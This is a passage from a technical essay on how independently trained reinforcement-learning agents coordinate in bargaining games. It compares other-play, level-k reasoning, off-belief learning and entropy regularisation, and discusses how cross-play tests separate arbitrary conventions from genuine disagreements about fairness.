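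In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, meeting at one concert gives payoffs of (3, 2) and meeting at the other gives (2, 3). Over ten rounds, agents that take turns can start at either concert, and both plans give total payoffs of (25, 25). Swapping the players and the concerts together turns one plan into the other. Two self-play agents with opposite starting points would never meet, because both would switch concerts after every round.

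Other-play scores each of these plans at half its self-play total of 50, because two independently relabelled agents start at the same concert half the time. The agents do better if they choose at random until they first meet and then take turns. This loses about one round on average and earns a total of about 45. They may still need a tie-breaking rule to choose between taking turns and staying put, but they no longer need to agree in advance on who goes first.

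Other-play can therefore help two developers a good deal if they already share a bargaining rule, because it removes many of the arbitrary choices in applying it, but they have to get the rule from somewhere else.

### Rules that depend on units

The claim is weaker for utilitarian and egalitarian developers. Neither rule is scale invariant, so the proof fails at its first step. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, doubling player 2's payoffs produces a role swap that exchanges the utilitarian meeting with the egalitarian one.

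Whether the role swap resolves the disagreement depends on why the developers chose their rules. A committed utilitarian and a committed egalitarian both treat the players' payoffs as comparable, so neither could accept the doubling as a mere relabeling. Without the doubling, the game has no role swap, and their disagreement remains, as it does for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky developers.

Other developers may be less committed to their rules. Stastny and colleagues write that they chose a utilitarian and an inequity-averse welfare function largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning methods can maximise them. When a developer chose both the rule and the reward scale for practical reasons, rescaling the rewards is reasonable, and some of the apparent disagreement about fairness may come from the units.

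### Short menus

Real negotiators often choose from a few standard packages instead of a continuous range, and limiting the options can create symmetries that the full game lacks. Suppose the Union and the risk-averse candidate may choose only between tariffs of 9/49 and 25/49, or about 18% and 51%. The payoffs, with the Union's first, are (40/49, 3/7) and (24/49, 5/7). Multiplying the candidate's payoffs by 8/7 gives (40/49, 24/49) and (24/49, 40/49), so swapping the players' roles exchanges the two tariffs, as in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. This works because the original pairs have the same product, 120/343. Xu and Yoshihara use swaps of this kind in one of their proofs. Other-play would treat the two tariffs as interchangeable, although no symmetry of the full tariff game connects them.

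A role swap cannot exchange the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes, even on a short menu. It can exchange two options only if their payoff products are equal, and in a convex problem the Nash outcome has a higher product than any other. In the capped pie, the products are 2,500 for (50, 50) and about 2,222 for (66.7, 33.3). A menu containing only those two splits therefore has no role swap, as long as the developer keeps the players' payoffs separate.

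Adding the payoffs together removes this protection. Suppose a developer trains on the total payoff and, to save time, deletes player 1's demands below 50, since player 2 has no use for more than 50 units. Player 1 can then demand 50 to 100, and player 2 can demand 0 to 50. One relabeling swaps the players, subtracting 50 from player 1's old demand and adding 50 to player 2's. Every pair of demands keeps the same total, so compatible demands stay compatible and the shared reward doesn't change. This relabeling is therefore a symmetry of the shortened game with a summed reward.

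The new symmetry lowers the other-play score of the 50–50 convention to 62.5 and that of the Kalai–Smorodinsky convention to 70.8. Only (75, 25) still scores 100, because it is the one efficient split that the symmetry leaves in place, but neither developer wanted that split and neither rule recommends it. With separate payoffs, the relabeling is not a symmetry, because no change of units turns player 1's payoffs of 50 and 100 into player 2's payoffs of 0 and 50 while keeping disagreement at zero. A developer can avoid the problem by working out the symmetries from the full game and the separate payoffs before shortening the menu or combining the rewards.

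## Methods that go beyond exact symmetries

Other-play does not help separate training runs agree on a split in the capped pie, because no symmetry of that game exchanges one split with another. Several later methods don't need exact symmetries and could make runs agree even here. The split they agree on depends on the developer's choices, such as how a random partner behaves or how much noise to add. Researchers built these methods for players who share a reward, so the bargaining examples below go beyond the published tests.

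### Expected return symmetries

One option is to keep other-play but allow more relabelings. *Expected Return Symmetries* accepts a relabeling if it turns the best policies into other best policies, even if it changes the game. Suppose two players get the same total reward by matching on action 0 or on action 1, but the reward arrives immediately for one action and a round later for the other. Swapping the actions changes when the rewards arrive, so the swap is not a symmetry of the game. The method still accepts the swap because it turns one of the best conventions into the other.

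The exact definition uses policies that make occasional mistakes. A Boltzmann policy chooses action a after history h with a probability proportional to

exp( Q(h, a) / α ),

where Q(h, a) is the expected return from taking that action and α, the temperature, sets how random the policy is. Costly mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones. Take all the Boltzmann policies with the highest self-play return at a given temperature. A relabeling of actions and observations is an expected return symmetry if it maps every policy in this set to a policy in the set. The mistakes matter because a policy that never errs gives no information about what a relabeling does to the moves it never makes.

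To find these relabelings, a developer trains several self-play policies and freezes them. The developer then picks two actions to swap and trains a neural network to translate the observations so that the relabeled policies still score well. After trying many swaps, the developer keeps the relabelings that preserve the return best and uses them in other-play. In the Hanabi experiment, each simulated developer started with 6 policies, tried 64 random swaps and kept 11 relabelings.

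Agents trained by self-play scored 4.02 in Hanabi cross-play. Other-play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 color relabelings and to 21.64 with the 11 learned relabelings, while self-play scores stayed close to 24. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which the agents have different information, cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The method also cannot break the tie between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-stage lever game, because no relabeling of actions and observations turns one plan into the other.

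Training on total payoff in the capped pie gives both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky conventions a score of 100. If each player has only the demands those conventions use, a relabeling that swaps 50 and 66.7 for player 1, and 50 and 33.3 for player 2, turns each convention into the other.

Despite the equal scores, this relabeling is not an expected return symmetry. Under the Nash convention, player 1 loses the whole deal by mistakenly demanding 66.7, while player 2 loses only 16.7 units by mistakenly demanding 33.3. A Boltzmann player 2 therefore errs more often, about 3.4% of the time at α = 5. After the relabeling, the same mistakes raise player 2's demand from 33.3 to 50, which breaks the deal. The average total falls from 99.4 to 96.6, so the relabeled policy is not among the best. The learning procedure might still accept this relabeling, because it keeps those that lose least,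 even if they lose something.

If it did, other-play would favor neither convention. *Expected Return Symmetries* scores a policy by pairing it with each relabeled version of itself, relabeling one seat at a time. The policy's pairing with an unrelabeled copy of itself counts twice.

| Demands of players 1 and 2 | With itself | Player 2 relabeled | Player 1 relabeled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
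| 50 and 50 (Nash) | 100 | 83.3 | 0 | 70.8 |
| 66.7 and 33.3 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 100 | 0 | 83.3 | 70.8 |
| 50 and 33.3 (cautious) | 83.3 | 100 | 100 | 91.7 |

The cautious pair wins because each of its demands is compatible with both conventions. Once deployed, two cautious agents earn 83.3 together and leave 16.7 units unclaimed. Averaged over the two seats, a cautious agent earns 41.7 whether it meets a Nash agent, a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent or another cautious one. If a rival is equally likely to follow either rule, a Nash agent averages 37.5 and a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent 33.3, both less than the cautious agent's 41.7. The rival does better still, averaging 50 against a cautious agent whichever rule it follows.

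This result depends on relabeling one seat at a time. If each agent draws its own relabeling, as in the original version of other-play, every policy becomes an even mixture of its two demands and scores 70.8, so the cautious policy has no advantage. The two calculations would agree under a true symmetry, but here relabeling both players turns the cautious pair, which scores 83.3, into demands of 66.7 and 50, which score zero.

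The method does not help developers who have already chosen different rules. If a developer trains on the product of the payoffs, the Kalai–Smorodinsky split is not among the best policies, and searching that developer's own agents would not find it.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning does not use relabelings. Every developer starts from the same level-0 agent, which acts uniformly at random. The level-1 agent learns the best reply to level 0, the level-2 agent learns the best reply to level 1, and so on. A random partner follows no convention, so the level-1 agent has none to learn. In principle, two developers who train this way arrive at the same policies.

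Hu and colleagues tried this in Hanabi while developing other-play and got poor cross-play scores. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, made it work by training all the levels at the same time. When they trained one level after another, each level adapted to the quirks of one fixed partner. The level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs, where it bombed out in about 20% of games.

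When all five levels trained together, each agent's partner kept changing, and the same two scores were 23.47 and 23.16. The cross-play score between level-5 agents rose from 17.17 to 22.14. Adding a final agent that learned to play with all the levels raised the cross-play score to 23.29. That agent also scored 16.59 with a bot that imitates human players, while an other-play agent scored 8.55.

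In the demand game, the best reply to a random partner has a familiar form. Suppose player 1 demands x, and let g(x) be the most that player 2 can then have. If player 2's demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to its maximum a₂, the deal succeeds with probability g(x)/a₂. Player 1's expected payoff is

x · g(x) / a₂.

Since a₂ is fixed, player 1 does best by maximising x · g(x), which is the Nash product when disagreement payoffs are zero. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so both level-1 demands belong to the Nash solution.

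In the capped pie, player 2 never demands more than 50, so player 1 can demand up to 50 without risk. If player 1 demands x > 50, its expected payoff is x(100 − x)/50, which falls as x rises, so it demands 50. Player 2's expected payoff from demanding y is y(100 − y)/100, which rises until y reaches the cap of 50, so it also demands 50. These level-1 demands are best replies to each other, so all higher levels make the same demands.

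In *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, Nakayama (1988) credits this result to Anbar and Kalai's *A one-shot bargaining problem* (1978). Nakayama also reports Roth's objection that such models do not explain why the players would hold these beliefs. In *On the N-Player Bargaining Problem*, Glycopantis and Muir (1997) appeal to the principle of insufficient reason, under which someone with no information about a rival treats all the rival's choices as equally likely.

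That principle is hard to apply to the capped pie. Nakayama notes that uniform beliefs look implausible when one player can still gain something while the other gets its maximum. Here, player 1 can get 50 even when player 2 gets its maximum, so player 2 has little reason to expect player 1 to demand less than 50. The table shows how the level-1 demands change with the assumed partner and the reward.

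| Reward | Assumed random partner | Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | All demands equally likely | 50 | 50 |
| Own share | Player 1 never demands less than 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Own share | Player 1 tends to demand a lot, player 2 a little | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Total payoff | All demands equally likely | 50 | 0 |

In the third row, the chance that player 2 demands at most y is proportional to √y, and the chance that player 1 demands at most x is proportional to x². These beliefs produce the Kalai–Smorodinsky split as readily as uniform beliefs produce the Nash split. They would fail Nakayama's condition that the agreed split should be the one the beliefs make most likely, because they make (80, 20) the most likely efficient split. But a developer who programs a level-0 agent doesn't have to satisfy that condition.

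In the last row, player 2 demands nothing because any demand risks losing whatever player 1 would have taken. Higher levels do not converge in this row. At level 2, player 1 responds to the demands of 50 and 0 by demanding 100 and player 2 responds by demanding 50, which are incompatible, and at level 3 the agents return to 50 and 0. The second row also alternates between (50, 25) and incompatible demands of 75 and 50.

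Even "uniformly at random" is ambiguous when the actions are not measured in payoffs. In the tariff game, the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the risk-averse candidate's is √t. If each side expects the other to name a random tariff, the Union offers up to 0.5, which maximizes its expected payoff (1 − t)t, and the candidate asks for at least 0.33, which maximizes √t(1 − t). They reach a deal but leave a gap between their demands. If each instead expects random payoffs, both name the Nash tariff of 0.33. A program that picks uniformly from a list of tariffs implements the random-tariff version, which leaves the gap.

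In Nash's 1953 smoothing argument, demanding a larger share also raises the risk of failure, but the risk arises because players are unsure of the size of the pie. A level-1 agent knows the size exactly but knows nothing about its partner. Smoothing also produces an equilibrium at every step, while level-1 demands such as (50, 25) need not form an equilibrium.

*Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game* connects the two arguments by making each player slightly uncertain about the other's demand, then shrinking that uncertainty to zero. The limit is the Nash solution if the players are equally uncertain, and otherwise a weighted version of it that gives the less uncertain player the larger share. As in Duman and Trockel's result for smoothing, the Nash solution depends on treating the players' uncertainty alike.

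### Off-belief learning

A level-1 agent expects its partner to keep acting randomly, so it never learns a plan that needs the partner's help. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes this problem. At every step, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a random policy had made them, but assumes that both players will act well from then on. It relies on what the moves reveal directly, such as the color named in a Hanabi hint, and ignores any private meaning they might have.

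A small communication game shows the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong guess loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb, remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, at a penalty of 5, or quit for a reward of 1.

- Self-play agents use the bulb, but some runs make "on" mean cat and others dog. They gain 10 or lose 10 in cross-play, depending on whether their codes match.
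- A level-1 agent in the role of Alice quits, because it expects Bob to guess at random even if he can see the pet.
- Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5, with their own partners and with partners from other runs.

Hu and colleagues prove that, in turn-based games, off-belief learning produces exactly one policy for a given starting policy and a fixed positive temperature. A developer can then repeat the process, each time interpreting past moves as if the previous level's policy had made them. In Hanabi, the first level scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play with almost no use of conventions. The fourth level scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play.

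In multi-round bargaining, off-belief learning would remove arbitrary codes, such as treating an opening demand of 61 as a promise to settle for 50. It would also remove inferences that bargainers need. If a rival has demanded exactly 50 for five rounds in a row, an off-belief agent that started from a random policy treats those demands as accidents and expects the rival to follow the agent's own policy in the next round. The agent therefore can't discover that the rival follows a different rule. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture how people often adapt to each other and form conventions during a game.

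In a one-shot demand game there are no past moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Its guarantee of a single policy fails even when two players only have to match on one of two equally good actions. Hu and colleagues address this by having the players choose in a fixed order without seeing each other's choices. The second player treats the first player's choice as random, and the first player anticipates what the second will choose. Hu and colleagues warn that the order may change the result.

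In bargaining, the order in which the players choose can change who gets what, even if both orders are efficient. Suppose the developers train on the total payoff in the capped pie. If player 2 chooses second, it demands nothing, as in the last row of the level-k table, and player 1 takes all 100 units. If player 1 chooses second, it demands 50, and player 2 demands the other 50.

The problem remains when players have separate rewards. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the payoffs are (4, 1) for meeting at B and (2, 2) for meeting at S. If each player cares only about its own payoff, whoever chooses second goes to its favorite concert, because that is the best reply to a random partner, and the other player follows. Agreeing on an order would make separate runs compatible, but it would also decide which player gets its favorite concert. Hu and colleagues leave games with separate payoffs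 to future work.

### High entropy regularisation

The last method adds noise to ordinary self-play. Many learning algorithms already give an agent a small bonus for entropy, or varied choices, to keep it exploring. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a much larger bonus can make separate runs agree.

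Let α now be the weight on the entropy bonus. The policies stop changing during training only when each agent chooses its actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), the Boltzmann form that expected return symmetries also use. When α is small, several pairs of policies may meet this condition, one for each convention. Forkel and colleagues proved that every game with a shared reward has a finite threshold for α above which only one pair meets it. Training then converges to this pair from any starting point, and every symmetry of the game leaves the pair unchanged.

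The theorem covers policies stored as a table of probabilities and updated by following the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version of the paper also covered ordinary training in separate, noisy steps, but that part of the proof contained a mistake. Forkel and colleagues still conjecture that the wider claim is true. If the bonus instead counts future entropy as part of the agents' reward, they may steer towards situations that allow more randomness, and two incompatible conventions can persist however large α is.

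A policy with so much noise may play badly, so after training the developer removes the noise by making the agent always take its most probable action. Forkel and colleagues call this greedification. In one example, two players choose among three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 whenever either chooses the third. Some ordinary self-play runs settle on the first action and others on the second. Once α passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every run favors the third, and the greedified agents always earn 1.

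The method works very well in Hanabi. The table compares two-player scores. The maximum score is 25, but no policy can reach it in every game.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 |
| Level-k, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 |
| Level-k with a final agent trained on all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 |
| Other-play with expected return symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |
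| Off-belief learning, original fourth level | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Off-belief learning, newer version, sixth level | 24.35 | 24.30 |
| Self-play with α = 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Self-play with α = 0.05, greedified | 24.49 | 24.46 |

Small differences between rows may reflect the implementation. Other-play scored 8.61 in *Expected Return Symmetries* and 21.77 in the comparison by Cui and colleagues. But the last two rows come from the same research group, and raising one setting, α, raised cross-play by nine points. The effect was even larger for four-player teams, which scored 0.31 in cross-play at α = 0.01 and 24.30 at α = 0.05.

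Developers would not have to agree on the exact value of α. In Hanabi, agents trained with different values cooperated almost perfectly as long as the values were high enough and close together. In most layouts of the original Overcooked game, greedified cross-play scores were also high under heavy noise. In some layouts, the scores kept improving up to α = 0.50, although earlier researchers had used at most 0.1.

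Heavy noise can lead to a poor policy. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, runs agreed only when α was so high that the agents learned almost nothing. In a version of the pet game where removing the barrier costs 8, Alice could still earn 2 by removing it, but above the threshold she quits for 1 because a noisy Bob might guess wrong even after seeing the pet.

Another failure resembles the ten-lever game. Suppose matching on either of two actions pays 3 and matching on a third pays 2. Against a nearly random partner, the first two have higher expected payoffs, so greedified agents choose between them at random and average 1.5. Other-play would choose the third action and earn 2. Heavy noise would also keep agents from choosing the 0.9 lever in the ten-lever game.

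### Noisy bargainers

Forkel and colleagues' threshold exists whether or not the game has any symmetries. High entropy can therefore make runs with the same objective agree in the capped pie, which other-play cannot do. At very high α, each agent's partner is close to random, so the greedified demands approach the level-1 replies. The table shows these demands for three shared rewards and, for comparison, for agents that each maximise their own share.

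| Reward in training | Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 50 | close to 0 | about 50 |
| Product of the payoffs (Nash) | 50 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| The smaller of the two fractions x₁/100 and x₂/50 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Own share | 50 | 50 | 100 |

For instance, when the reward is the product, player 2's expected reward from demanding y against a random player 1 is y(100 − y)²/200, which is highest at y ≈ 33.3.

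The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky developers' agents now reach a deal in every pairing, with an average total of 79.2, compared with 41.7 when each agent demands exactly what its rule recommends. They always agree because their demands are cautious. Player 1 can demand 50 without risk, and a nearly random partner makes any larger demand unattractive. This caution leaves between 16.7 and 25 units unclaimed even when a developer's own agents play each other. As α falls, each developer's agents can return to the split its rule recommends, so agents from different developers can clash again.

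Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no safe choice of this kind, so noise does not remove the clash there. For a developer who trains on the sum of the two players' payoffs, going to B against a nearly random partner is worth 2.5 and going to S is worth 2, so every greedified run goes to B. For a developer who trains on the minimum of the two payoffs, every run goes to S, where the minimum is higher. Each developer would see perfect agreement among its own runs, but when paired with each other, the two developers' agents would always go to different concerts.

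If each player instead learns from its own payoff, the game falls outside Forkel and colleagues' theorem, but it is small enough to solve directly. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 go to B. Training can come to rest only where

p = σ( (6q − 2) / α ) and q = σ( (3p − 2) / α ),

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Economists call such a pair a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The slope of σ is never more than ¼, so p changes by at most 6/(4α) for each unit change in q, and q by at most 3/(4α) for each unit change in p. When the product of these limits is below 1, which happens once α exceeds about 1.06, the equations have only one solution.

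| α | Player 1 goes to B | Player 2 goes to B | After greedification | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 75% | 55% | both go to B | (4, 1) |
| 2 | 61% | 48% | player 1 goes to B, player 2 to S | (0, 0) |
| 5 | 54% | 48% | player 1 goes to B, player 2 to S | (0, 0) |

Above α ≈ 1.44, each player chooses the concert it prefers. All runs produce this same behavior, so cross-play and self-play scores are equal, and both are zero. A developer who looked only at the gap between them would think the training had succeeded.

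When α is between 1.06 and 1.44, the agents always meet at player 1's favorite concert. Player 1 has larger payoffs, so the same amount of noise affects it less, and player 2 learns to follow. This advantage comes entirely from the units in which the payoffs are measured. If the developer doubles player 2's payoffs and keeps α at 1.2, the equations have stable solutions at both concerts, and separate runs can again settle on different ones.

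The form of the noise also matters in the demand game. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) studies populations whose members play this game repeatedly and occasionally make mistakes. If all mistakes are equally likely, the lasting norm is the Nash solution. For mistakes that follow the logit rule, which has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policies above, the paper derives new bargaining solutions. Two developers who both train with heavy noise could therefore end up with agents that favor different splits if those agents make different kinds of mistakes.

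## Testing whether the disagreement has gone

A low cross-play score shows that agents clash but not why, so a developer can't tell from the score alone which problem to solve. A Nash agent and a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent average 41.7 units over the two seatings of the capped pie because their developers chose different rules. The two runs of the crude learner in the uncapped pie, which settled on (70, 30) and (55, 45), average 42.5 when they exchange partners, even though they share a program and an objective.

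*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends cross-play between independent training runs to check for arbitrary conventions in cooperative problems. Bargaining needs further comparisons because the agents may also differ in their training code or in the idea of fairness they learned to pursue.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) separates cross-play between runs of one learning algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms. A test for bargaining agents can use smaller steps and add one difference between the agents at each step.

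| Comparison | What differs between the agents | Likely cause of any additional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | nothing | poor training |
| Between seeds | the random seed | arbitrary labels, or several equilibria of one objective |
| Between implementations | seed and code | code details that affect which convention a run learns |
| Between objectives | seed, code and objective | different views of what is fair |

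Suppose the four scores are 100, 90, 88 and 40. Changing the seed lowers the score by 10 points, changing the code lowers it by 2 more, and changing the objective lowers it by another 48. Even if a method made all runs with the same objective agree perfectly, most of the 60-point loss would remain.

Runs can disagree in the seed comparison for two reasons. To tell which applies, a developer can apply each symmetry of the game to one run's policy before pairing it with the other run. If some relabeling restores the self-play score, the runs differed only in labels, as when one takes the left item and the other the right. If none does, they learned conventions that no symmetry connects, such as (70, 30) and (55, 45).

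With many runs, it helps to group them by convention first. *ConventionPlay* does this with a cross-play matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the return when agent i plays with agent j.

Every comparison should cover both seatings and report them separately. In the capped pie, a developer who tested a Nash agent only in seat 1 against a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent would find a loss of 16.7% and miss the complete failure in the other seating.

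A technical fault can also look like a disagreement. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament between nine kinds of negotiator competing for scarce demand. One learned negotiator did badly because its input values in the tournament did not match those it had seen in training. Developers can catch such faults by repeating the self-play test inside the program that runs the cross-play test. If an agent no longer reaches its training score with its own partner, it has a technical fault, not a disagreement about fairness.

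### The 2021 experiments

The published paper by Stastny and colleagues compared agents that had the same welfare function with agents that had different ones, in four games. Two of the games have one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players do well if neither betrays the other. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2, so the players cooperate by each collecting only their own color.

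The other two games are bargaining problems: repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and a version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. In the Coin Game, the players can take the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and only the player of the matching color can take the Disagreement coin. Always sharing the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but favors one player. Under a welfare function that also rewards equality, the other player sometimes gets to take a Disagreement coin.

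The researchers used two learning algorithms. LOLA, which takes account of the other side's learning, has no explicit welfare function. The other algorithm, a form of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a welfare function chosen by the developer. It also learns a punishment policy that minimises the partner's reward, and it switches to punishment when it detects a betrayal. Some tit-for-tat agents maximised the total payoff. Others maximised an inequity-averse function,

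V₁ + V₂ − β · E|e₁ − e₂|,

where V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected returns, e₁ and e₂ are running sums of their rewards that give recent rewards more weight, and β sets the penalty for inequality.

Payoffs in different games are hard to compare, and scoring every pair by one welfare function would favor the developer who had chosen it. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave each pair of policies π the score

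max over w of [ w(π) − w(π_d) ] / [ w(π_w) − w(π_d) ],

where w ranges over the welfare functions in the experiment, π_d is a pair of policies that fails to cooperate, and π_w is the best pair according to w. A pair earns the full score of 1 if it is optimal under any of the functions.

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky illustrates this, with the minimum payoff used in place of the inequity-averse function. Meeting at Bach, for payoffs of (4, 1), scores 1 because it has the highest total. Meeting at Stravinsky, for (2, 2), scores 1 because it has the highest minimum. Alternating, for (3, 1.5), scores only 0.9, although it is the solution under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. The score therefore depends on which welfare functions the researchers include.

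In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, the score fell slightly when the paired agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The table shows the tit-for-tat scores for the bargaining version of the Coin Game.

| First agent maximises | Second agent maximises | Score |
|---|---|---|
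| Total payoff | Total payoff | 0.82 |
| Inequity-averse function | Inequity-averse function | 0.95 |
| Total payoff | Inequity-averse function | 0.12 |
| Inequity-averse function | Total payoff | 0.92 |

The two mixed pairings average 0.52, but one fails almost completely and the other does better than two agents that both maximise the total. In this game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for a betrayal and punished it.

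In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the researchers discarded some tit-for-tat runs that were meant to maximise the total payoff but learned to meet at Stravinsky. Those runs would have clashed with others that had the same objective, so the reported loss between agents with the same welfare function is probably too low.

The LOLA runs had no stated welfare function, so the researchers sorted them by outcome. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all outcomes were egalitarian. They labelled the runs that came slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian", and pairing these with the other runs caused little additional loss.

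Measuring distances could make such sorting less arbitrary. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) uses average squared distances to compare the profits of self-taught pricing programs with eight theoretical outcomes, including an equal split and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the capped pie, the squared distance from a run that settled on (55, 45) would be 50 to the Nash split and 272 to the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. A developer could then report that the run is closer to the Nash split but matches neither.

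### The working draft

An earlier draft by Stastny and colleagues, dated March 2021, covers only two repeated games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Its inequity-averse function has separate penalties for being ahead and for being behind, unlike the one in the published paper. The table gives the draft's average payoffs for Bach or Stravinsky, from 40 training runs of each kind.

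| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | (2.69, 1.34) | (1.30, 0.70) |
| Tit-for-tat, total payoff | (3.97, 1.01) | (3.87, 0.97) |
| Tit-for-tat, inequity-averse | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| Tit-for-tat, one agent of each kind | – | (0.00, 0.00) |

The total payoff for LOLA agents falls by about half, from 4.03 in self-play to 2.00 in cross-play. For tit-for-tat agents that maximise the total payoff, it falls by only 3%. Choosing a welfare function in advance seems to remove most of the disagreement between seeds, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways. But when the developers choose different welfare functions, their agents never meet at the same concert, regardless of which role each agent plays.

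Neither the draft nor the published paper tested other-play. It would have had little symmetry to exploit in this game, because the two concerts are not interchangeable by either total or minimum payoff.

### Changing the code but not the reward

In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether other-play agents still cooperate when their developers write the code differently. They call the comparison cross-implementation cross-play. For two implementations A and B, each trained with S random seeds, the score is

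(1/S²) · Σ XP(Aᵢ, Bⱼ),

where the sum covers every run i of A and every run j of B, and XP averages the two seatings.

The researchers trained agents on the cooperative card game Yokai. They started from three kinds of neural network and two levels of entropy bonus, then varied other details, such as the learning rate schedule, weight initialization, number of layers and discount on later rewards. This produced 22 implementations, each trained with eight seeds, giving 176 policies. The researchers kept the 11 implementations that scored at least 5 in self-play.

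Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in cross-play (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Using different implementations therefore made no detectable difference, although the first interval is wide enough to allow a gap of a few tenths of a point.

This is encouraging for developers who agree on other-play and on the reward, but the study never varied the reward. It also tested only one game and one base algorithm, and its results don't cover the 11 implementations that failed to play well.

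Implementation details can matter more when agents train without other-play. Forkel and colleagues varied a setting that controls how much ordinary self-play relies on the agent's own estimates of future reward. In Hanabi, with an entropy weight of 0.05, raising this setting from 0.5 to 0.9 left self-play scores at about 24.4 but raised cross-play scores from 7.9 to 24.5. They ran only four runs per setting, and the 7.9 figure is very uncertain.

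Some details that are harmless in a cooperative game may change a bargaining agent's objective. In a negotiation with several rounds, for example, the discount factor determines how much an agent would give up to reach a deal sooner. Developers who use different discount factors are, in effect, training for different objectives, and a bargaining test should count that as a change of objective.

### How many pairings are independent?

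Forkel and colleagues also point out a common mistake in the error bars on cross-play scores. Eight training runs give 56 pairings of one run's player 1 with another run's player 2. Researchers often treat the 56 scores as independent, but each run appears in 14 of them, so one unusual run affects all 14.

Suppose seven of eight runs share a convention and earn 100 with each other, while the eighth earns nothing with any of them. The 56 ordered pairings average 75, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 5.8. If each run instead appears in only one pairing, there are four observations, three of 100 and one of 0. The average is still 75, but the standard error is 25.

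The larger error estimate is more realistic, because another eight runs could easily include no unusual run, or two. The average over all 56 combinations is still a fair estimate; only its error bar is too small. For independent pairings, the standard error is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and m is the number of pairings.

Wolski and colleagues used independent pairings for their confidence intervals. Their results show why a few seeds are not enough, since in one implementation three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest. Two developers with different objectives can use the same method if each trains eight agents. The agents are matched into eight pairs, one from each side, and each pair plays in both seatings, which gives eight independent results.

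### Tests with learned negotiators

In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) paired 113 learned negotiators with one another in a game called Deal or No Deal, tossing a coin to decide who moved first. Two players divide five to seven items of three kinds. Each player values the whole collection at 10 points but has private values for the individual items. They take turns making offers, up to ten in total, and get nothing if they fail to agree.

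The table shows the product of the two agents' average payoffs for three of these pairings and for each agent paired with a copy of itself.

| Pairing | What the agents maximise | Together | With their own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coop" and "Fair" | both maximise the product of payoffs | 43.70 | 44.51 and 42.56 |
| "Comp1" and "Comp2" | inequity-averse payoff; own payoff | 24.68 | 24.70 and 25.44 |
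| "IndRL" and "Comp2" | both maximise their own payoff | 16.05 | 23.48 and 25.44 |

The two agents that maximise the product lose nothing by meeting each other, as expected. But the pair with different objectives also does about as well as its members do with their own copies, while two agents that each maximise their own payoff do about a third worse. The results cannot isolate the effect of the objective, because the agents in that last pair learned in very different ways. IndRL trained by simple self-play, and Comp2 trained by planning ahead against a growing set of opponents. The coin toss also averages away any difference between the seats. None of the agents used other-play or aimed for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

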